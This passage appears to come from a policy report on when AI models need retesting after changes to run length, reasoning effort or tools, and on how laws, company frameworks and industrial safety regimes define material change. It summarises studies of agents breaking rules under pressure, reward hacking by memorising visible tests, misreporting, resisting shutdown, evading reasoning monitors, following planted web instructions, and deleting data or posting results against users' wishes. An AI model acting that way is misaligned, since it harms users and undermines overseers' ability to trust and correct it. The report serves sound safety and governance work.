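Real agents do not have a constant chance of misbehaving per step, so assuming one can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose instead that one task in 200 leads the agent to break a rule within the first 50 steps, and that it never misbehaves otherwise. The short test would again find 0.5%, but the rate would still be 0.5% after 2,000 steps. Counting bad episodes in short runs cannot distinguish this agent from the one that reaches 18%. Recording the step at which each violation first occurs would help.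 *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that statistic along with tests that lengthen the run.

The risk can also grow as a run goes on. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of states, defined by how much sensitive data the agent has been exposed to, how much access its tools have gained and whether its actions can be undone. The chance of a violation depends on the current state. The researchers found a sharp point of no return, after which a violation was very likely, in some kinds of task but not in others. Without supervision, all the agents in their experiments eventually reached a violation.

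*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with the same model settings, first for at most four turns and then for at most ten, against an automated attacker that adapted to the agent's replies. The clearest increase was in the long-horizon instability category, where the share of unsafe episodes rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Under the constant-chance formula, a rate of 62.9% in four turns would have risen to about 92% in ten. The real increase was smaller, probably because the scenarios that were easiest to break had already failed by the fourth turn.

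Longer runs are also associated with more misbehavior when there is no attacker. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents negotiated with each other, and the rate of misaligned behavior, such as misreporting, rose with negotiation length, more sharply when the agent's user was present. The researchers did not assign the lengths, though, so a difficult opponent might have caused both the longer negotiations and the misbehavior.

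Tasks that need longer runs can also raise the rate. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked the features in combination. The study measured reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the work it stands for, as the gap between the two pass rates. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000.

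That result mostly concerns a change in the tasks, the second bracket of the decomposition in the first section. Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap as agents kept revising the same program, which comes closer to changing run length alone. More rounds of revision did not remove the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. The gap is only a proxy for misbehavior, because an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together also has one. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap were incompetence. But incompetence clearly doesn't explain at least one case, in which a 2,900-line "compiler" looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

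How long an agent works depends partly on whether it stops when it gets stuck. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and independently varied whether the scaffold pressed the agent to finish and how a user responded while it worked. They wrote three tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a documented rule, for example by deploying unapproved software or deleting records under a legal hold. In each, the agent could safely stop and report the problem instead. The pressure consisted of an instruction to finish the task and up to six reminders when the agent tried to stop early.

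The reminders doubled the rate of rule violations, from 56 of 192 episodes (29.2%) to 112 of 192 (58.3%), and the rate rose in all four models. The one commercial model broke no rules in 48 episodes without the reminders and broke them in 27.1% of episodes with them. Multiplying the earlier odds cannot predict that rise, because the earlier odds were zero. Pressure to continue changes the model's instructions as well as the number of steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of run length. The tasks were also impossible by design, and ordinary work would give much lower rates.

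A scripted user who asked the agent to justify each action reversed much of the effect. With the reminders still on, the violation rate for the three open-weight models fell to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% they showed without reminders. When the user instead told the agent that they trusted it, the rate was 65.3%, statistically indistinguishable from the 68.8% with no user. Instructing the agent to keep written notes on the reasons for each decision also helped when there was no user, cutting the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% across the three models that received the instruction. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the notes in every episode but broke the rules as often as it did without the instruction.

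OpenAI has already run into the limits of short tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The model posted results publicly when its user had asked it to post them only internally, and in another case tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

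OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

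The model was new, and its training for long tasks probably made it more persistent than its predecessors, so the effect of longer runs cannot be separated from the effect of different weights in this account. The evidence for the repair is also weaker than a full retest would provide, because there were few replays and a replayed model does not always attempt the same action again. The gap in the tests would apply to an older model too. If a company raises an existing agent's time limit from ten minutes to ten hours, tests built for short runs will not measure what it does in the ninth hour.

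Of the three settings, run length has the most predictable direction of effect. Letting a run continue cannot lower the chance that it contains a violation, because earlier violations still count. The increase can be anything from zero to tens of percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the user. Capping the number of steps reverses the increase in later runs, but it also stops the agent from doing the long jobs people wanted it to do.

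### Larger reasoning budgets

Users can often change a reasoning budget themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a control for choosing low, medium or high effort (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Such a product runs at several reasoning budgets from the day it is released.

More reasoning can make a model safer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models used before answering. In some tests the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 to an arithmetic problem, and in others the attacker planted instructions on a web page the model was reading. As the models reasoned longer, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. OpenAI had not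 trained the models against these attacks.

There were two exceptions. Where the rule was open to interpretation, as with a request for information that might help someone commit a crime, attackers could find wordings whose success did not decline with more reasoning. In some other settings, attacks became more successful at first and then less successful as reasoning increased, possibly because a model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to carry out what the attacker wants. A developer that tested only the lowest and highest budgets could miss a higher misbehavior rate at a medium one.

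Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 smaller open models, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. For example, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. According to the researchers, the gains came because their prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, and longer reasoning gave the models more room to notice and apply that rule.

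Those figures concern the final answer. When the researchers also counted the reasoning text, longer reasoning worsened the results on every kind of test. R1-Qwen-14B, for example, kept planted instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens and less than 20% with 16,000. The formula from the step example explains why. If each token of reasoning has at least some small chance p of containing forbidden material, a chain of L tokens contains some with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which approaches 1 as L grows. The final answer can still be safe, because the model can correct itself before it finishes.

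So the effect of a larger reasoning budget depends on whether misbehavior counts only in the final answer or also during the reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding the reasoning from users is not enough if the model can call tools while it reasons, since a harmful call has already happened by the time the model reconsiders. Developers who allow such calls should therefore not rely on robustness results from final answers alone.

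The benefit of a larger reasoning budget also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation added more robustness to models that were already robust, and proposed that reasoning helps most when the attack resembles training data. If that is right, a fragile model would gain little from a larger budget, and its developer could not rely on results from a more robust model.

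The best-known results in the other direction come from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They gave nine models questions that earlier researchers had written to probe attitudes relevant to AI risk. One set includes a question about how the model feels about being unplugged in favor of a better assistant, with "okay" and "not okay" as the possible answers. As reasoning lengthened, Claude Sonnet 4's share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while OpenAI o3's rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71% to 72%. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to end, while doubting whether the feeling was real.

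These figures are limited evidence about conduct because they record only what a model chose in a two-option question, and none of the models had any means of resisting shutdown. The researchers also picked this set out of 15 because its trends were clear. Most of the other results were flat or noisy, and Gema and colleagues conclude that this kind of worsening depends on the model and task. On questions about accepting correction, some models answered worse once reasoning was switched on, but further reasoning made little difference. A developer might therefore treat switching reasoning on as a bigger change than raising the reasoning limit.

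Their work on ordinary puzzles shows that a reasoning setting can be a poor measure of how much a model reasons. They asked models simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant information. In some tests they requested a reasoning budget, and in others they set no budget, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt and no set budget, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. No such drop appeared when the researchers set the budget, which had only a modest correlation with the amount of reasoning the models produced. Two models set to "high" effort, or the same model on two kinds of task, may therefore produce very different amounts of reasoning.

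### What system cards report by effort level

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety tests, now include results for more than one effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance across effort levels instead of giving a single score. It also plots two safety measures against the length of the model's reasoning. The first is how well a second model can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning, which generally improves as the reasoning gets longer. The second is how often a model can follow an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A lower rate is better, because a model that can control its reasoning might hide things from a monitor. At about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, followed such instructions 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

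On one set of moral questions, Sol's reasoning gave a monitor fewer clues than GPT-5.5's. But Sol also reasoned more briefly, and the difference shrank substantially when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. If a retest uses the same effort setting for both versions of a product, a difference in reasoning length can therefore look like a difference in behavior.

The card's evidence on how reasoning effort affects misbehavior is indirect. OpenAI simulated the use of Sol as a coding agent inside the company by having it continue real, earlier sessions. Sol took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rate stayed low. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely, and it saw stronger effects when the system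 prompt stressed persistence. Because this comparison is between two models, it doesn't measure how the rate changes when a user raises the same model's effort from medium to high.

Another test in the card looked for reasoning about how a grader would score the model. Most of its evaluations ran at a single effort level, while the simulation of real use ran at a mixture of levels that matched actual use. The mixture gives an estimate of the average rate across users, but it cannot show whether one level is over a red line. The estimate also goes out of date if users move to higher settings.

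Capability results are little help in choosing which effort level to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 needed a correction two days after publication, because Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), agents at higher effort solved more tasks overall but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. If misbehavior follows the same pattern, the average rate could stay the same while the model starts to misbehave on particular tasks, and the developer would have to compare results task by task to find them.

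### When one setting moves the others

A higher effort level can also change how much an agent does in a run and what it attempts. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve the training of AI models. From the lowest to the highest effort setting, the median agent's test runs within the same four hours rose from 4 to 16, and its output tokens rose from 11,000 to 109,000. The share of submissions that altered the learning algorithm rose from 8.0% to 64.0%, while agents at low effort mostly adjusted minor settings. None of this is misbehavior, but an agent that attempts more ambitious changes over more steps has more opportunities to overstep.

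The direction of the effect varies, however. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared six models at default and high reasoning effort. High effort raised the overall scores of five models and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Some tasks included a problem in the shared workspace that was nobody's responsibility, which a good teammate would notice and raise. On 28 such tasks that Kimi could solve alone at both settings, it passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace where the problem lay. The benchmark also recorded whether models gave in or held their ground. In 66 matched pairs a model gave in only at high effort, and in 37 only at default effort, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

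*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that as effort rises, agents can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already have, and more on looking things up, checking results and recovering from errors. Each lookup adds text to the context, so a company that changes only the default effort may also change how many steps the model takes and how much text it reads. A retest that keeps the old number of steps to make the comparison fair will miss part of the change that users experience.

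## What do AI laws and developers' policies say about retesting?

AI laws and company policies generally require new safety work when a model changes "materially" or "substantially", and mostly let the developer judge whether a change qualifies. They differ in which changes they name, which harms they cover and whether the developer must finish the work before launch.

To compare these laws and policies, suppose a developer has been selling a chat assistant for three months and now adds a browsing tool that can read public web pages and fill in forms, without changing the model's weights. The experiments described earlier give reason to expect some change in behavior, because tools tend to weaken refusals and web pages can contain hidden instructions. But the developer can't predict from those experiments how large the change will be for this model.

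### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. The Safety & Security Chapter of the European Commission's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply. Its drafters assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

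A company that has signed the code must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification must include a safety margin that allows for changes after the assessment, such as gains in capability. This margin is the gap between the tested upper bound U and the red line L in the first section's inequality. The code sets no minimum margin. It also lets companies define their risk levels by capability alone, so a company can comply without setting a red line for a misbehavior rate.

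Measure 7.6 deals with changes after release. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute (the computation a model uses when it runs, including its reasoning).
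- The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because its tests do not predict behavior outside the test environment.

To update the report, the company must go through the full assessment again. It must identify the systemic risks, analyze them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After adding a browser, for example, the company could probably keep its results on what the model knows about pathogens without any tools, but it could not keep a low rate of following hidden instructions that it had measured without web pages.

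If a company's deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the company must finish both the assessment and the report before it makes the change available. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update. A bug like the one that kept deleting Claude Code's reasoning or a customer's switch to a new agent framework would fall under this looser deadline. The company must normally give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the complete one up to 15 business days later.

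The code's glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and Measure 7.6 lists additional tools as an example of how a model can change. A company would therefore have difficulty arguing that adding a browser changes its product but not its model. Adding the browser is a deliberate change to the model, so the company only has to decide whether the change is material, a term the glossary does not define.

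The answer should depend heavily on what the company tested before release. The code requires tests to match the model's expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolding and tool access. That context includes integrations the company plans, and those it knows are used with similar models unless it can rule out similar use of its own. Many chat assistants can already browse the web, so a company will often have had to test its model with a browser before release. If it did, launching the browser later does not undermine a justification that already took it into account. If it tested the model only in a chat window, it would be hard to call the browser an immaterial change.

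The company also has a commercial reason to call the change immaterial. The code suggests that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods, so the product team may have to wait about a month if it calls the browser material. Otherwise, it can launch the same day.

### The six-month update and the lighter tests

A company might add many small tools, none of which seems material by itself. The code partly addresses this by requiring an updated report at least every six months for each company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already passed an assessment.

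The no-change exception to the six-month rule is stricter than the rest of Measure 7.6 because it omits the word "materially". Read literally, any new tool since the last report rules out the exception, so ten small additions that never triggered an update would have to be assessed together. The six-month rule does not apply to a company's less capable models, even if they have many users and keep gaining features.

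The "similarly safe or safer" exception is weaker protection against drift. In these comparisons "model" means a single version, so a company could try to compare the assistant with a browser to the same assistant without one. It would have to show that:

- it does not foresee a materially different way for the systemic risk to come about
- the new version scores no higher on small benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases
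- it knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen

The benchmarks in the middle condition measure only what the model can do. Bai and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 did its ordinary work about equally well on different agent frameworks but followed hidden instructions far more often on one of them. The last condition covers propensities, but a company that runs only capability benchmarks may not know that a propensity has changed.

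The code also provides for something close to a screening test, a small test used to decide whether a full retest is needed. Measure 1.2 requires companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety framework. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. Depending on the results, the company may broaden its assessment or start the full process. A sensible company would make each new tool a trigger, and would run the lighter test on the browser before deciding whether adding it is a material change.

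These tests do not have to meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation, so there is no minimum number of runs. If the company runs 50 episodes with the browser and finds no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Such a test would probably detect a jump as large as the one DrugAgent caused in GPT-5.2, but not a rise from 0.3% to 2%.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

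The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules cover the whole product, whatever model it uses, and take effect later than the rules for general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

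Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider determined at the time of the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Medical device regulators also approve some changes in advance, with more detailed procedures.

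The general chat assistant in the example is not a high-risk system, but suppose a vendor uses it to rank job applicants and look them up online with the browser. If the vendor planned for browsing and covered it in the initial assessment, it can switch the browser on without a new assessment. Otherwise it has to work out whether the browser affects compliance. An applicant could hide instructions on her website for the assistant to rank her first, which is relevant to robustness and cybersecurity. But the vendor cannot know how often that would work without testing it.

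This makes the definition partly circular, because the vendor needs test results to decide whether it must do the assessment that would produce them. The word "materially" in the code of practice raises the same problem, but there the vendor can use the lighter tests to decide. Article 3(23) does not specify how much testing a vendor must do before concluding that a change is not substantial.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. An employer that connects its own browser to the vendor's product could therefore become responsible for a new assessment.

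### Substantially modified models in California

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

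California's law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Despite the similar wording, the AI Act requires a new assessment of a substantially modified system, while the California law requires the developer to publish a report on a substantially modified model. The report summarizes whatever assessments the developer's framework called for, so the law adds no particular test. If the framework states that new tools do not substantially modify a model, adding the browser requires neither a new report nor a new test, but if it counts any tool with access to the open web as a substantial modification,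 the developer must publish a report at launch. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows the California law and is likely to raise the same difficulty.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under the California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. For models covered by the AI Act, its grounds for updating a Model Report are narrower than the examples in the code.

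| | European Commission's code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model | Capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute | Capabilities change materially through further training |
| Change in use | Use or integration into AI systems changes materially | Use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk |
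| Incident | A serious incident or near miss, involving this model or a similar one | A serious incident |
| Six-month rule, most capable models | The company provides an updated report | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| No update needed if | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

OpenAI presents its grounds as examples, so leaving out new tools does not mean it would ignore them, and the summary does not replace the code it has agreed to follow. The two versions of the six-month rule are harder to reconcile. Suppose adding the browser leaves the assistant's capabilities about the same but doubles how often the assistant obeys hidden instructions. Under the code, the affordances have changed, so the no-change exception does not apply, but under OpenAI's wording the company could decide no update is necessary.

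OpenAI's rule on lighter tests is also looser. OpenAI may run them "from time to time", and the triggers may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The browser is not an updated model in the ordinary sense, so it would probably have to meet the second trigger. This is circular again, because a lighter test is one of the main ways to find out whether the risk profile has changed. OpenAI's framework also gives no separate criterion for when a model is "substantially modified", although California requires large developers to explain how they decide this.

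OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the most extreme risks, takes one precaution against later changes. It treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and ways of drawing out a model's abilities keep improving. To test for the upper end of a model's abilities, OpenAI uses the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and, where necessary, a variant of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

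This is a good reason not to repeat every capability test after every change. If OpenAI has tested a model with a browser and a strong scaffold, and assumed that it can do somewhat more than the tests showed, an ordinary browser in a chat product probably does not make the model more capable than OpenAI assumed. The argument does not work for misbehavior rates. A variant trained not to refuse has different tendencies from the product, and the scaffold that brings out the most ability may not be the one that causes the most harm. DrugAgent, for example, made GPT-5.2 worse at hard science questions but far more compliant with harmful requests. Developers also need an upper bound on a misbehavior rate to show that it is below a red line, so a lower bound would not help them.

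A rule in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the framework's capability thresholds and poses a resulting risk that OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. This includes significant changes to an existing model's deployment conditions that make earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable", such as letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features.

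Whether the browser qualifies depends on how OpenAI argued that the model was safe. The framework describes several ways to argue that a model won't cause harm through misalignment, including that it consistently follows instructions and that the system's design gives it no channel through which to cause harm. A browser that can fill in forms opens such a channel, so it undermines the second argument. It affects the first only if it changes how well the model follows instructions, which OpenAI would have to test.

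In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model. It also recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, which can reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a browser led the assistant to submit unwanted forms for a few hundred users, the harm would fall far short of that.

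### From fixed intervals to risk reports at Anthropic

A company can avoid arguing over which changes are material by retesting on a schedule. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning, tools and better ways to draw out abilities. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

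Under Anthropic's original rule, the next round of tests would have included the browser without anyone judging its importance, though the browser might have been in use for almost three months by then. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their methods. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

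The same review found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. A schedule ensures that tests happen regularly, but they can still use a weaker configuration than the one customers have.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, introduced Risk Reports that assess risk across all of the company's deployed models. Anthropic planned to publish them every three to six months, and later revisions refined how it updates its view of individual models between reports. Under version 3.4 (2026), effective July 8, 2026, a Risk Report describes the models' safety at the time of publication and explains how capabilities, possible threats and safeguards fit together. This approach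 suits configuration drift better than a test of the bare model, because an assessment of deployed products should include their tools. But unless Anthropic issues an update between reports, customers might use a new browser tool for months before a report covers it.

Version 3.4 also has a threshold that a model can cross without any change in its weights. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to sabotage something important. A model used for drafting emails may be far below this threshold but may cross it once it has access to a company's code, computing systems and safety research. Access to public web pages alone would not be enough. Anthropic recommends that all developers whose systems cross the threshold make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out sabotage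 with catastrophic consequences. For its own models, Anthropic promises to describe their capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation too, but does not guarantee it.

Outsiders have a say mainly over whole reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on an assessment of marginal risk. Outside review was mandatory only if a model met the very high bar of being "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers. None of these rules gives outsiders a routine role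 in deciding whether a new tool needs a test.

### METR's template

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written a template policy that developers can copy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the EU code, and the November 2025 version also includes parts of the California law. METR says it does not consider the template state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

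The template is more specific than the company policies about when to run lighter tests. During development, the company would run them:

- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before giving new teams access to the model
- before giving the model new tools or other abilities
- before using it for significant internal operations
- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks

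In METR's template, a new tool triggers a lighter test even if nobody considers the change material. The trigger comes before the model receives the tool, so the company can still stop the launch if the result is bad. The template leaves a blank for the company to justify its chosen triggers, as the code requires.

The template applies these triggers "during development", and it is unclear whether that covers adding a browser to an assistant that has been on sale for three months. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes later development by the provider, even after release. This suggests that adding a browser could count as development. A company could equally claim that development ended when the model went on sale, in which case a new tool would not trigger a lighter test under this part of the template. Since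 the code requires lighter tests throughout the life cycle, a company that adopts the template should remove "during development" or state that it includes product changes after release.

Under the Commission's reading, a later version of a model does not count as a new model, so it does not automatically get the full assessment that a new model needs before release. Whether a change after release gets a full assessment therefore depends largely on Measure 7.6 and on how the company interprets "material".

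Like the code, the template requires a full assessment before release and whenever there are material changes to the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances, or to the assumptions behind the company's decision that the risk was acceptable. The template adds the word "configurations", which makes it harder to argue that a new system prompt or reasoning budget is not a change to the model. The reference to assumptions is more useful still, because it gives the company something specific to check. If the company assumed that the assistant could read only what the user typed, it can see without running a test that the browser makes that assumption false.

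### What the developer still has to decide

These texts do not specify how large an increase in misbehavior is material, and they rarely make clear which configuration a company should compare the new one with. Suppose a model's tested rate is 0.2% and its red line is 1%. Adding a browser raises the rate to 0.5%, saved passwords raise it to 0.8%, and permission to make purchases raises it to 1.1%. If the company compares each version with the previous one, it may call each 0.3-point increase immaterial. Comparing the final version with the tested one would show an increase of 0.9 points, which takes the rate over the red line.

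The EU code provides a better basis for comparison, because Measure 7.6 refers to the justification in the Model Report. That report must include the system prompt, describe the versions on the market and explain how the company drew out the model's abilities in its tests, so the AI Office has a partial record of the tested configuration. For the six-month update, however, the code refers to changes since the last report, so the baseline moves forward each time.

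A company's decision that a change is immaterial is also hard for outsiders to check. The code requires companies to record the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but it does not specify whether these include a decision not to retest. An official who does not know about the browser has no reason to ask for that record. If companies had to keep a dated list of changes, with a sentence on why each did or did not need a test, the AI Office could at least review the decisions after an incident.

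The rules require even less when someone other than the developer makes the change. If a customer connects the assistant to a browser through a third-party agent framework, the EU code treats this as a change in the model's integrations, and the developer must act within a reasonable time after becoming aware of grounds for an update. If the developer never finds out, this requirement does not take effect. Outside high-risk uses, the provisions described here do not require the customer to test the combination.

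These rules may also fail to cover most of the misbehavior measured in the experiments above. If the browser raises the assistant's rate of submitting forms without permission from 0.1% to 2%, that is a serious problem for a business with thousands of users. The EU code lists a tendency to act against human intent as a possible source of systemic risk, but it requires a retest only if the change undermines the case that large-scale harm is unlikely. California's law and OpenAI's frameworks focus on catastrophes, and the conformity rules apply only to high-risk systems. The developer of an ordinary chat assistant could comply with all of them without ever measuring the new rate.

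## How do aviation, nuclear power, railways and chemical plants decide which changes need review?

Industries with dangerous equipment had to define a "material" change long before AI developers did. Plants and airlines constantly change parts, software and procedures, and nobody could reassess a whole refinery or aircraft each time. The law therefore gives someone a question to answer before each change. At a chemical plant, the question is whether a new part meets the old specification, and at a nuclear plant, it is whether the change makes an accident more likely or a new kind possible. Railway companies weigh six features of the change, and in aviation one question is whether the assumptions behind the original approval still hold.

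### Chemical plants review everything except like-for-like replacements

The simplest test comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Its 1992 standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers sites that hold large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, except for a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Employers can replace a worn valve with another of the same specification without review, but a valve made of a different metal from the one specified needs review, even if everyone expects it to work better.

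Before the change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorize it. The employer must also train the affected workers before restarting the process. If the change alters the plant's written safety information, such as the safe limits for temperature and pressure, a further review must confirm that the equipment matches its design before the chemicals go back in.

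The standard sets no minimum size for a change, so an employer cannot skip the review by predicting that the effect will be small. The employer only has to judge whether the part meets the specification, which an engineer can usually check. This creates paperwork for many harmless changes. The review doesn't have to include a test or OSHA's approval, so a written argument can be enough.

OSHA can fine an employer that skips a required review by wrongly treating a change as a replacement in kind, but the standard has no special procedure for finding such mistakes. The employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years and update its hazard analysis at least every five. It must also start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. A wrong classification could therefore go unnoticed for years if no such incident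 occurs.

### The Flixborough explosion

The 1974 Flixborough disaster in England shows what can happen without such a review. The Nypro works there made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot, pressurized cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. Each reactor stood slightly lower than the one before, and short pipes 28 inches wide connected them, with flexible metal bellows to absorb small movements. In late March the staff found a leaking crack in the fifth reactor, so they removed it and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe to restart production.

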